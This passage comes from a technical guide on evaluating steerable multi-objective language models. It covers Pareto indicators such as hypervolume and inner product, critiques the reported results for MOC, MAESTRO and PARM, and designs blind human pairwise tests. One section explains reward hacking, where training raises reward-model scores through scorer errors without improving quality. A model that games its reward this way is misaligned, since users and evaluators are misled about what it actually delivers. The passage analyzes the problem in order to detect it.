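A steerable model can respond in the right order and in even steps, and still give every user a worse answer than another model would. To compare the trade-offs, researchers plot a model's average scores, with one point per weight setting, and reduce the plot to a number called an *indicator*. Indicators measure three things: how close the points come to the Pareto front, how widely they spread, and whether each weight setting produced the right point.

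Two invented models show how much the choice of indicator matters. As the weight on objective 1 goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, model A scores (1, 4), (2, 3) and (4, 1). Model B scores (3, 3) regardless of the weight.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

*Hypervolume* is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of score combinations that at least one of the points matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, an evaluator can sort the points by their first score and add up vertical strips. If the reference point is (0, 0), A's strips are 1 wide and 4 high, 1 wide and 3 high, and 2 wide and 1 high, so its area is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. B covers a 3-by-3 square, so its area is also 9. A different reference point can break the tie in favor of either A or B.

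| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.25 | 6.25 | B |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| (−10, −10) | 189 | 169 | A |

With the reference point at (−c, −c), A's hypervolume is c² + 8c + 9 and B's is c² + 6c + 9, so A leads by 2c. A's best score on each objective is 4, while B's is 3. When the reference point is distant, this difference adds a long strip of area along each axis, while a nearby reference point gives more weight to the middle, where B is better.

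Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score on each objective over all methods and weights, then subtracting 10% of the range. This keeps every point above the reference, but the result depends on which other methods are in the comparison. With only A and B, the reference point is (0.7, 0.7), and B wins by 5.29 to 3.89. Adding a much worse third model that scores (−9, −9) moves the reference point to (−10.3, −10.3), and A wins by 197.5 to 176.9.

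A point's *hypervolume contribution* is the hypervolume that would be lost without it. With a reference point of (0, 0), A's three points contribute 1, 2 and 2. With (−10, −10), they contribute 11, 2 and 22, so the two ends of the sweep matter far more. Like hypervolume, contribution depends on closeness and spread but not on which weight produced the point. It is useful for finding wasted settings, because if a point contributes nothing, another setting scores at least as well on every objective. Lee and colleagues found that many of MAESTRO's settings on the Reddit summaries were dominated in this way.

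Contribution can also serve as a training signal. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. The resulting model has one fixed balance of these goals and is not steerable. After each step, they measured how much the new version added to the hypervolume of the best earlier versions, and multiplied the next rewards by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(contribution). The multiplier is 0.5 for a version that adds nothing and approaches 2 for a very large contribution. Using GRPO with half of the weight on accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut the average answer from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825.

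Lu and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging over each front, and they warn that a better average doesn't guarantee a better front. For example, B's average is higher than A's (2.33, 2.67) on both objectives, but B never reaches the 4 that A reaches at each end.

### Distance and spread

*Inverted generational distance* is the average distance from a point on a reference front to the model's nearest point. Lower is better. It reflects spread as well as closeness, because a gap in coverage leaves part of the reference front far from any of the model's points.

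Since a language model's true front is unknown, the evaluator has to build a reference front from the best points of all the models tested. For A and B, these are (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1). A's distances are 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. B's are 2.24, 0 and 2.24, which average 1.49. A does well partly because it supplied two of the three reference points.

*Sparsity* measures how far apart neighboring points are. In the form common in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the evaluator sorts the scores on each objective, squares the gaps between neighbors, adds the squares over all objectives and divides by the number of gaps per objective. For A, this is (1² + 2² + 1² + 2²)/2 = 5. Lower values mean a denser set of choices, but points crowded into one corner also get a low value.

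*Mean pairwise distance* is the average distance between all pairs of points, which is 2.83 for A. He et al. use it as a measure of diversity, where higher is better, but one terrible setting far from all the others would raise it. Neither sparsity nor mean pairwise distance measures closeness to the front, since subtracting 5 from every score changes neither. They also don't show whether the points are evenly spaced. The gap-based measures described earlier are needed for that.

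### Indicators that use the weights

Suppose a fault swaps the two ends of A's control. A user who puts all the weight on objective 1 now gets (1, 4), and a user who puts it all on objective 2 gets (4, 1). The hypervolume is still 9 because the set of points hasn't changed, so hypervolume can't show that a control works.

The *inner product* can reveal the fault. It is the weighted total of the scores at each setting, averaged over the settings tested. A's totals are 4, 2.5 and 4, which average 3.5. After the swap they are 1, 2.5 and 1, which average 1.5.

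Two other indicators, from Lee and colleagues, use the same weighted totals. The *minimum scalarized return* is the lowest total over the tested weights, so it measures the result for the user whom the model serves worst. The *preference gap*, mentioned earlier, is the highest total minus the lowest.

| Indicator | Depends on closeness to the front | Depends on spread | Depends on which weight produced which point | A | A with its ends swapped | B |
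|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Yes | Yes | No | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Inverted generational distance | Yes | Yes | No | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.49 |
| Sparsity | No | Yes | No | 5 | 5 | Undefined |
| Mean pairwise distance | No | Yes | No | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Mean inner product | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Minimum scalarized return | At one weight | No | At one weight | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
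| Preference gap | No | Partly | Unreliably | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The preference gap is calculated using the weights, but it stays at 1.5 when the control is reversed. The minimum return is no more reliable, since B has the best minimum return even though it does not respond to its weights.

B's inner product is also close to A's, because a model can get a high value from good answers alone. An evaluator can separate the two sources. With two objectives, w as the weight on objective 1 and an average weight of 0.5,

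mean inner product = ½ × (average r₁ + average r₂) + Cov(w, r₁ − r₂),

where the covariance is taken over the tested settings. The first part is the general level of the scores and the second comes from control. A's 3.5 splits into 2.5 + 1.0, the swapped version's 1.5 into 2.5 − 1.0, and B's 3.0 into 3.0 + 0. Shuffling the weight labels, as suggested earlier, gives the first part on average. The second part uses r₁ − r₂, the difference that a perfect weighted-sum model can never lower as w rises.

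The inner product fits the exchange-rate reading of a weight. At equal weights, it gives all three of A's points the same score because the rewards at each point total 5, but a user who expected a balanced answer might not consider them equally good. Like any weighted sum, the inner product also depends on the units of each reward.

The minimum return and the preference gap have a worse problem, because they depend on each reward's zero point as well as its units. Adding 10 to every score on objective 2 changes no human comparison, but A's totals become 14, 7.5 and 4, and B's become 13, 8 and 3. A now has the higher minimum, 4 against 3, although B had the higher one before.

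Measuring shortfalls avoids this. At each weight, the evaluator subtracts the model's total from the best total any tested model reached at that weight, so a constant added to a reward cancels out. A's largest shortfall is 0.5, at equal weights, and B's is 1, at both ends of the weight range. In their theory, Lee and colleagues describe a similar quantity, the largest gap between MAESTRO and a model trained separately for each weight. They trained such models for their plots but left them out of their tables of indicators.

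### When one set is better than another

One set of points *dominates* another if every point in the second has a counterpart in the first that is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse isn't true. An indicator is *Pareto compliant* if it always gives the dominating set the better value. Hypervolume is compliant as long as the reference point lies below every score.

Inverted generational distance, the average distance from each reference point to the model's nearest point, can rank a dominated model above the one that dominates it. Suppose the reference front is (0, 10), (8, 8) and (10, 0). One model always scores (7, 7), and another scores (2, 7) and (7, 2). The first model dominates the second, but its average distance is 5.55 and the second model's is 4.43, where lower is better. The second model gets the better result because its points lie nearer the ends of the reference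 front. It also scores better on mean pairwise distance, since the first model has only a single point.

Compliance doesn't help when neither set dominates the other, as with A and B. B beats one of A's points but can't match the other two on both objectives. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, proved that no single number or finite list of numbers calculated separately for each set can show, for every pair of sets, whether one dominates the other. A single number fails because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, while dominance leaves many pairs of sets unordered. A higher hypervolume therefore rules out domination by the other set, but it doesn't show that the first set is better everywhere.

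Indicators that compare two sets directly can show whether one dominates the other. One of them, the additive epsilon indicator, is the smallest amount an evaluator would have to add to every score in one set for its points to match or beat every point in the other. That amount is 1 whether the evaluator raises A's scores to cover B or B's to cover A, so neither set dominates. If only one of the sets needed an increase, the other would dominate.

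### MOC's results and unequal numbers of weights

He and colleagues report these values for versions of Llama-2-7B, in normalized reward units:

| Method | Weight settings | Hypervolume, humor and helpful | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Mean pairwise distance, humor and helpful | Mean pairwise distance, harmless and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.176 | 10.220 | 1.439 | 1.600 |
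| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 6.692 | 9.257 | 1.260 | 1.363 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 6.769 | 9.047 | 1.057 | 1.110 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 6.100 | 8.905 | 1.005 | 1.015 |

Nearly all of MOC's average advantage comes from humor and helpfulness, where its hypervolume is more than twice that of any baseline. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume is only 10% larger than that of Rewards-in-Context.

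MORLHF's five settings also make the comparison uneven, because adding a point can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. For example, suppose two models have the same front, a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and both produce the point on it that matches each weight. The evaluator tests one model at MORLHF's five weights (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) and the other at all eleven.

| Indicator | Five weights | Eleven weights | Which number of weights looks better |
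|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.45 | Eleven |
| Sparsity | 0.13 | 0.02 | Eleven |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.68 | 0.57 | Five |
| Mean inner product | 0.73 | 0.70 | Five |

Testing more weights raises the hypervolume by 22% here with no change in the model, which is more than MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness. But this bias shrinks to about 2% if the reference point moves to (−1, −1). He et al. don't give the reference point for this table, so it's hard to say how much of MOC's lead is real. The bias is too small to explain the humor result.

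The mean pairwise distances have the opposite bias. MORLHF's 1.057 is slightly above Rewarded Soups' 1.005 on humor and helpfulness, but having only five settings would give MORLHF an advantage of about 20% if both sets of points were evenly spread, so the order might well reverse in a fair test. MOC's lead in diversity over MORLHF is probably larger than it looks. All five of MORLHF's weights are on MOC's grid, so He and colleagues could recalculate every indicator at the shared weights without generating any new text.

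The comparison with MODPO is more lopsided. MODPO has a hypervolume of 3.745, compared with 10.22 for MOC, but He and colleagues trained MODPO only at equal weights because each additional setting requires another training run. On the straight front above, a perfect model would score 0.25 if tested only at the midpoint and 0.45 if tested at eleven settings. A single point can't show how good a method's front is, so the result is weak evidence that MODPO is worse.

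MOC also has higher hypervolumes than Rewards-in-Context at the randomly drawn weights described earlier, this time measured from a reference point of (−3, −3). On humor and helpfulness, its lead ranges from 2% to 21% over the four groups of weights, compared with 112% at the trained weights. He and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of values because the random weights don't cover the whole front. But the values are higher at the random weights, and incomplete coverage would make them lower. The hypervolume of Rewards-in-Context rises from 6.7 at the trained weights to an average of 16.5 at the random weights on humor and helpfulness, but only from 9.3 to 9.7 on harmlessness and helpfulness. A single change of reference point is unlikely to explain both increases, so the two pairs of objectives may have had different reference points at the trained weights.

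### MAESTRO's results

Lee and colleagues give all four of their indicators as averages over five seeds. The last column below is the sum of the two before it, which equals the average total at the weight that each method serves best. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, with LLaMA-2-7B:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Best-served weight |
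|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 |

MAESTRO leads on all four published indicators. Its hypervolume lead over Bone Soups is about 1.1, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.11, so it is unlikely to be noise. MAESTRO's preference gap is small partly because its minimum is higher and partly because its maximum is lower. The best-served user gets 1.92 under MAESTRO and 2.41 under Bone Soups. For humor and helpfulness, the figures are 2.19 and 2.49. A lower maximum is reasonable for a method that trains on the weights it serves worst, but a smaller gap shouldn't count as an improvement when a lower maximum produced it.

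The summarization results are less consistent.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Best-served weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 | 1.871 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 | 2.072 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 | 1.080 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 | 1.684 |
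| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 | 2.521 |

Panacea has the lowest hypervolume and the highest inner product. It has the worst minimum and the best maximum, so very high totals at some weights raise its average. The reference rule may explain why these totals hardly raise its hypervolume. If a point has an excellent score on one objective and the lowest score of any point on the other, it is above the reference on the second objective by only 10% of the range, so the area it covers is long but very thin.

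Lee and colleagues claim the highest hypervolume for MAESTRO on all three pairs of objectives. On summaries, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 0.008 and has a standard deviation of 0.111, so the two are tied. Rewards-in-Context has the smallest preference gap and by far the lowest maximum.

### PARM's results

Lin and colleagues tested PARM on 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and on 36 weightings of three objectives. MOD-w2s is a version of MOD that, like PARM, steers a frozen model.

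| Frozen model and objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-7B, two | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca-65B, two | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| Alpaca-65B, two | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| Alpaca-65B, two | MOD-w2s | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
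| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three | MOD-w2s | 42.92 | 0.92 |

The 7B comparison also included MOD (89.96 and 2.15) and Rewarded Soups (69.79 and 1.40), which fine-tune the base model instead of freezing it. In that comparison, GenARM comes second on hypervolume and last on inner product. This could happen for the same reason as in the swapped control, where good points exist but users don't get them at the weights that call for them. But the inner product would also be low if many of GenARM's settings scored badly and a few good ones made up the front, so the result doesn't prove that GenARM's order is wrong. Splitting the inner product into level and control would show which explanation is right.

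In a test of PARM's design, the inner product also changed much more than the hypervolume. Lin and colleagues replaced the small matrix that carries the preference weights with Panacea's simpler version, which uses only scaling factors. PARM's own matrix, in which every entry depends on the weights, had a hypervolume only 3% higher (104.42 versus 101.81) but an inner product 47% higher (2.38 versus 1.62).

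Lin and colleagues describe PARM's 2.59 against GenARM's 0.80 as a 223.8% improvement. This percentage means very little, because reward scores have no fixed zero. If both reward models added 5 to every score, the values would be 7.59 and 5.80, and the improvement would fall to 31% even though the difference would still be 1.79.

With three objectives, 30 of the 36 weight vectors are on the edges of the triangle, where at least one objective has no weight. The mean inner product therefore mostly reflects requests that ignore at least one objective. An evaluator who expects more balanced requests should average over a different grid or report the mean for the interior points separately.

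### Why values from different papers aren't comparable

All three papers report a hypervolume for Rewarded Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness: 8.905, 8.790 and 69.79. The first two come from different prompts, reward units and rules for the reference point, so their similarity is not a replication. The third also uses a different base model and different reward models. Because of these differences, the hypervolumes can't be used to compare how well Rewarded Soups did across the papers.

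A change of units alone can produce differences of this size. Multiplying both rewards by 3 multiplies the hypervolume by 9. This doesn't change the ranking of methods within one comparison if the reference point is rescaled too, because every method's hypervolume then changes by the same factor. A nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking, as it can for average scores.

Hypervolume ratios aren't comparable across different numbers of objectives either. MOC's hypervolume is 2.1 times that of Rewards-in-Context on humor and helpfulness, and 1.8 times with all three objectives (50.331 against 27.629). On a game with six objectives, it is 2.7 times that of agents trained on weighted sums. If each hypervolume were a box with equal sides, MOC's sides would be 46% longer with two objectives, 22% with three and 18% with six, so the largest ratio corresponds to the smallest advantage per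 objective.

### A small set to report

Three indicators and one plot are enough for most evaluations:

1. *Hypervolume from two reference points*, one just below the worst scores and one much further away. It is the only Pareto-compliant indicator among those above that score one set at a time. If the two reference points produce different winners, one model is better in the middle and the other at the extremes, and the evaluator should report that instead of a ranking.
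2. *The mean inner product, split into level and control.* The control part is zero for a model that ignores its weights and negative for one whose control is reversed, which hypervolume can't reveal.
3. *The largest shortfall at any weight*, with the weight at which it occurs. An average can hide a group of badly served users, and a shortfall doesn't depend on where a reward has its zero.
4. *A plot of the points with their weights written beside them.* It shows whether one set dominates another, and readers can recalculate any indicator if the scores come with it.

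The evaluator should also publish the reference points and report an interval for each number, using the same resampling of prompts as before. Kendall's tau is still necessary, because the control part can be large and positive even when a few settings are in the wrong order.

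## Checking whether people perceive the change

A model can pass every test described so far without its users noticing any difference between settings. Tests of order, amount and coverage mostly rely on reward models, so they measure changes in scores rather than what readers see. He and colleagues justify using reward models as a proxy for people by pointing out that these models learn from human choices between pairs of answers. That is a good reason to expect reward models to agree with people on answers like those in the training pairs, but a weaker one once training has pushed a steerable model toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

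### Why a score can rise when readers see no change

Researchers often train and test a model with the same reward models. Suppose a score is the quality a reader would perceive plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance across a language model's possible answers. Training for high scores then favors errors that raise the score as much as it favors quality, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Testing with the same reward model can't reveal this because it repeats the same errors. Harder optimization can make the problem worse, and at extreme weights even degenerate text can score well.

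Some of these errors have an obvious source, such as length or a stock phrase. The humor classifier that Lee and colleagues used for scoring favors short, casual replies. Their prompt also defines humor as "keep it brief and casual", with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. A model can therefore satisfy both the prompt and the scorer without making a joke. A user who asked for 80% humor would get a shorter answer and might reasonably think the control was broken.

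A real difference can also be too small to notice. Under the formula used to train reward models, people should pick the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1. Suppose answers from neighboring weights differ in score by 0.1 on average over 2,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The gap is then more than four standard errors from zero and looks clear on a plot, but readers shown one answer from each weight would pick the lower-scoring one almost half the time. The formula applies to normalized scores only after the evaluator converts them back to the original units.

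### Rescoring with other reward models

The check that takes the least effort is to rescore existing answers with different scorers. Lee and colleagues did this with every method's answers on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, scoring them for harmlessness and helpfulness. Their training scorers were two versions of GPT-2 large, one trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF and the other on the helpful part. The held-out scorers were a different reward model for each objective, neither of which had been used to train the models under test. The one for harmlessness was Harmless-RewardModel, from 2023.

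MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted its particular reward models rather than the objectives behind them, because it is trained to reproduce given scores from those models. This is plausible, but Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods in their BeaverTails table under the training scorers, so the change of scorer can't fully explain its poor result.

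On HH-RLHF, the half of every method's front that favors harmlessness got worse on both objectives. This is the yogurt problem described earlier, and it arises because the two harmlessness scorers rate refusals differently. Lee and colleagues prefer BeaverTails, where the problem did not arise, as the clean comparison. That makes sense for ranking methods, because the flaw affects all of them. But HH-RLHF is more informative for judging whether a control is faithful, because it shows that a control can rate well with one scorer and poorly with another.

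Lee and colleagues show the rescored results only as plots, without hypervolumes, so it is hard to tell how much of MAESTRO's lead survived. They publish correlations between scorers of different objectives, but none between a training scorer and its held-out replacement, which would show how different those two are. The check also leaves out humor, the objective whose scorer seems to match its name least closely.

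Even a perfect result would not show that people agree with the scores, because reward models can share biases. They may learn from the same human comparisons, or from different comparisons in which people tended to pick the longer answer. Suppose half the variance in each scorer's ratings comes from quality that readers perceive, a quarter from a shared bias toward long answers, and a quarter from its own errors. If training raises the training score by 1 point, the held-out score rises by 0.75 on average and perceived quality by 0.5. Rescoring therefore reduces the false gain only by half, from 0.5 to 0.25. The two scorers would still have a reassuring correlation of 0.75. Adding more scorers with the same bias would not remove the remaining false gain.

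### Evidence from model judges and visible behavior

Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as an independent judge to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of competing methods at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It judged one quality at a time, and a method won on a prompt only if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than its competitors', with larger leads on assistant conversations than on summaries.

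MO-ODPO was the best method by both the reward scores and the judge's verdicts, but the two measures may differ on the runner-up. ODPO Soups, which merges models trained on single objectives, was the only competitor that MO-ODPO didn't dominate on the reward scores. P-MORL, which also puts the weights in the prompt but trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, was the closest competitor in the judge's verdicts. The rule for winning may explain this difference, since it penalizes answers that do well on one quality and badly on the other. The smallest lead could also be noise. If half of 1,000 comparisons produced a winner, a lead of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

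A model judge may favor whichever answer it reads first, so Gupta and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept only verdicts that stayed the same. This removes verdicts from a judge that always picks the first answer, but some random guesses remain, because a judge that picks at random will choose the same answer twice half the time. The method also doesn't correct for a judge that likes long answers, since the longer answer is the same in either order. Anyone using it should report how many verdicts stayed the same after the swap and how often the longer answer won.

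For the summaries, the judge compared overall quality and conciseness, although the second training objective was whether the original post supported the summary. The reward model for that objective tends to score concise summaries higher, which is presumably why the judge compared conciseness. But a reader could notice that a summary is shorter without noticing any change in accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues describe their evaluation as similar to the one in *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024), whose method combines parameters according to the weights. They also note that the MOD paper found answers from Rewarded Soups qualitatively worse at weights that method had not trained on.

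Human judgments of weight-steered answers are harder to find, although some methods especially need them. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) generates answers at several nearby balances of helpfulness and verbosity, then uses a reward model to pick the one that best fits the requested balance. Scoring the chosen answer with the same reward model would favor whatever that model rates highly.

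An evaluator could ask people which of two answers better fits a stated balance, but this question is not very sensitive to small changes in weight. Mao and colleagues report that turning the preference direction by 5° or 10° left the weighted scores of the same answers correlated at about 0.98 to 0.99. Near equal weights, 10° is roughly the difference between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.59. If the scores are normally distributed, two weightings with that correlation rank a random pair of answers differently about one time in twenty, so even perfect raters would give nearly the same verdicts for both requests.

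For some objectives, the evaluator can count something that users see. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) measured how often models responded to ambiguous questions by asking for clarification. The prompt included one number that controlled clarifying questions and another that controlled replies with several answers. Raising the first number should have made clarifying questions rarer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more of them, and it did not respond to the second number. Gemini 3 Flash was moderately steerable. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, responded to the numbers after training.

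That result also raises doubts about model judges, because a model that misreads a number in its own instructions may also misread it when asked whether an answer is "70% humorous". Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should check a model's judgments before relying on them.

None of these studies asked people to compare two answers from the same model at different preference weights, which is the comparison a user makes when moving the slider.

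### A direct test with blind pairs

The evaluator can run this comparison as follows:

1. Pick the pairs of weights to compare. These should include the two ends of the range and some closer settings, such as 0.4 and 0.6.
2. For each prompt, generate one answer at each of the two weights, with the settings that users would have. Use different prompts for different comparisons.
3. Hide the weights and randomize which answer comes first. Remove text that gives the setting away, such as "Since you asked for mostly humor".
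4. Ask the rater, "Which answer puts more emphasis on humor?" The rater must pick one.
5. Mix in some pairs where both answers come from the same weight, and some from the two ends of the range.

A choice is correct if the rater picks the answer generated with the higher humor weight. Raters who can't see any difference will be correct about 50% of the time. Adding a "no difference" button would make the results depend partly on who took part, because cautious raters would press it more often than confident ones.

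The question is about emphasis rather than preference because a rater who dislikes jokes will prefer the less humorous answer but can still recognize which one has more humor. Preference is worth asking about separately, particularly if the evaluator suspects that a higher weight makes answers worse overall.

With two objectives, the evaluator should run the test once for each, using different raters, because someone who has just picked the funnier answer may assume that the other one is more helpful. The two tests can have very different results. For example, if a higher humor weight only makes the answers less helpful, the helpfulness raters will notice the loss, but the humor raters will find the answers no funnier.

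Pairs of answers generated at the same weight show whether the procedure favors one answer, for instance because of its position. Pairs from opposite ends of the weight range help identify raters who aren't paying attention, if the difference is obvious. If no rater can tell the ends apart, the problem is with the model or the question, and removing raters would only hide it.

It also helps to score pairs whose answers have nearly the same length separately. If raters are correct 70% of the time overall but only 50% on these pairs, they are probably responding to length. That may be acceptable for an objective like brevity, but not for humor.

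*But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used a similar design to check answers changed by activation steering. Raters recruited through Prolific each got 15 questions with three answers per question. They picked the most and least manipulative answers, which gives a full ranking of the three. The researchers randomized the answer order for each rater and also asked for a correctness score from 0 to 5. An evaluator could use the same format to compare three weights at once, with the correctness score as a check for side effects. The three comparisons within a ranking are not independent, so they provide less evidence than three separately judged pairs.

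### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose raters are correct with probability p. To distinguish this from chance with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the number of independent pairs needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

| True share of correct choices | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 53% | 2,178 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

Detecting a 60% success rate takes about 194 pairs, or slightly more with an exact binomial test. The 53% in the first row comes from the earlier example of single responses at neighboring weights. Confirming that people notice such a small step would take more than 2,000 pairs, and the result would hardly help a user.

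Having people rate 194 pairs would cost about $84 before fees, assuming two minutes per pair and the $13 an hour that the Prolific study paid. Training a steerable model takes many hours on an expensive processor, so cost is a poor reason to leave people out of the evaluation altogether.

These numbers apply only if the pairs are independent. Three raters judging the same two answers give less information than three raters each judging a different pair. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 104 pairs with three raters each, or 312 judgments, to match 194 independent pairs. If the only aim is to detect a difference, money is therefore better spent on new prompts than on extra raters. Extra raters are still useful for finding out whether people agree.

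Having several raters judge each pair can also show how the effect is spread across pairs. A 60% success rate could mean that every pair has a slight difference, or that a fifth of the pairs have an obvious difference and the rest have none. With three raters per pair, all three would agree on 28% of pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. In the second case, a user moving the slider would usually see no effect and occasionally see an obvious one.

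If no step is noticeable and the tests are independent, an evaluator who tests all ten steps of an eleven-point sweep separately has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Fitting one scale to all the choices makes better use of the data.

### From choices to a perceived scale

A *Bradley–Terry model* gives each weight a perceived value s, chosen so that

P(raters pick weight b over weight a) = σ(s_b − s_a)

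fits the observed choices as closely as possible. The same formula relates reward models to human choices, but here the choices come from people reading the steerable model's own answers. Only differences matter, so the evaluator can set the value at weight 0 to 0. The table shows an invented example.

| Humor weight | Average humor score from the reward model | Perceived value | Share picking this answer over the one from the previous weight |
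|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 52% |

The reward model's scores change in four equal steps, but people notice the middle two and barely notice the first and last. The same tests of order and amount apply to the perceived values as to any other score, and resampling the prompts gives an uncertainty interval.

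The scale also gives the smallest step that people can detect. A common threshold for detection is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. This threshold corresponds to a difference of ln 3 = 1.10 in perceived value. Interpolation between settings shows that a user who starts at a weight of 0 has to reach about 0.58 to detect a change, and one who starts at 0.25 has to reach about 0.63. From 0.5, no increase is large enough. The smallest detectable step therefore depends on where the user starts, so a single number for the whole slider would be misleading.

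A step can be statistically significant and still fall below this threshold. With enough pairs, an evaluator can show that raters who choose correctly 52% of the time are doing better than chance, but a user would not reliably notice a step that small. A report should give the estimated share of correct choices as well as the p-value.

The model assumes that people judge all the answers on a single scale, and the evaluator can check this by comparing answers from weights that are further apart. In the example, raters should pick weight 1 over weight 0 about 83% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time, the differences between neighboring weights add up to more than the model predicts. Raters may be using different cues for nearby and distant weights, or the weight may affect the answers to some prompts much more than others.

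The evaluator can use human choices to test the automated scorers. A reward model's score gap between two answers predicts how often people will pick the higher-scoring one. For a gap of 1, the prediction is 73% of the time. If people pick it only 55% of the time, the gap overstates the difference that readers see. The pairs need to come from all parts of the sweep, because a reward model may predict people's choices well at ordinary weights and badly near the ends.

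A model judge can fail in the opposite way, by detecting differences that people miss. It may correctly identify the higher weight in 90% of pairs because one answer is always slightly more casual, while people do so in only 55%. Its accuracy then doesn't show what users notice. The judge can still be useful for comparing many settings if the evaluator first measures how its choices relate to human ones, and repeats that measurement for each new model and objective.

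### When raters disagree about the objective

Raters may all see the same difference and still give different answers because they interpret the objective differently. For example, one rater may call a refusal to discuss the health benefits of yogurt more harmless than a useful answer, because a refusal can't hurt anyone. Another may say that the useful answer is just as safe, and that an unexplained refusal suggests the user did something wrong. If half the raters pick the refusal 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the average is 50%, the same as if they had all seen no difference and guessed.

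Showing raters some pairs twice separates disagreement from guessing. Raters who guess will often change their answer the second time, while those who define the quality being judged differently will mostly repeat theirs. The evaluator can then fit a separate perceived scale for each group of raters with similar choices, if each rater has made enough judgments.

A majority vote hides this information and makes differences look easier to see than they are. If three raters are each independently correct 60% of the time, their majority is correct 65% of the time. If each is correct 75% of the time, the majority is correct 84% of the time. Each user reads answers alone, so the share of correct individual choices better measures what users would notice.

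Instructions can reduce disagreement among raters. Because "manipulation" is ambiguous, *But what is your honest answer?* gave raters short descriptions of the types to look for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons for training reward models, used three to five independent annotators per sample and gave them different guidelines for different tasks. Annotators had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style, and they had to penalize answers in the wrong language on non-English tasks. They also needed relevant qualifications, such as software engineering experience for the coding tasks, without which a rater might mistake a confident answer for a helpful one.

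But detailed instructions also change what the test measures. If the evaluator tells raters that humor means brief and casual, as Lee and colleagues tell their model, the raters will probably agree with the scorer more often. That would show that the model follows its developers' definition, but not that someone who sets a slider labeled "humor" to 80% gets what they expect.

The best solution is to run the test twice, with separate groups of raters. One group sees only the label shown to users, and the other gets the developers' full definition. If both groups notice the change, the control works under either meaning. If only the second group notices it, the model has learned its objective but the label is misleading, so the interface needs a better name or an explanation. If neither group notices it, the reward model may be measuring something that readers don't recognize under either description,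 or the change may be too small to see.

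## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

A bad sweep can have several causes. If humor scores barely rise with the humor weight, the model may be unable to write funny answers, may not use the weight in its prompt, or may have trained on too few cases where the weight changed which answer was better. These causes need different repairs, so it makes sense to run a quick test to identify the cause before retraining.

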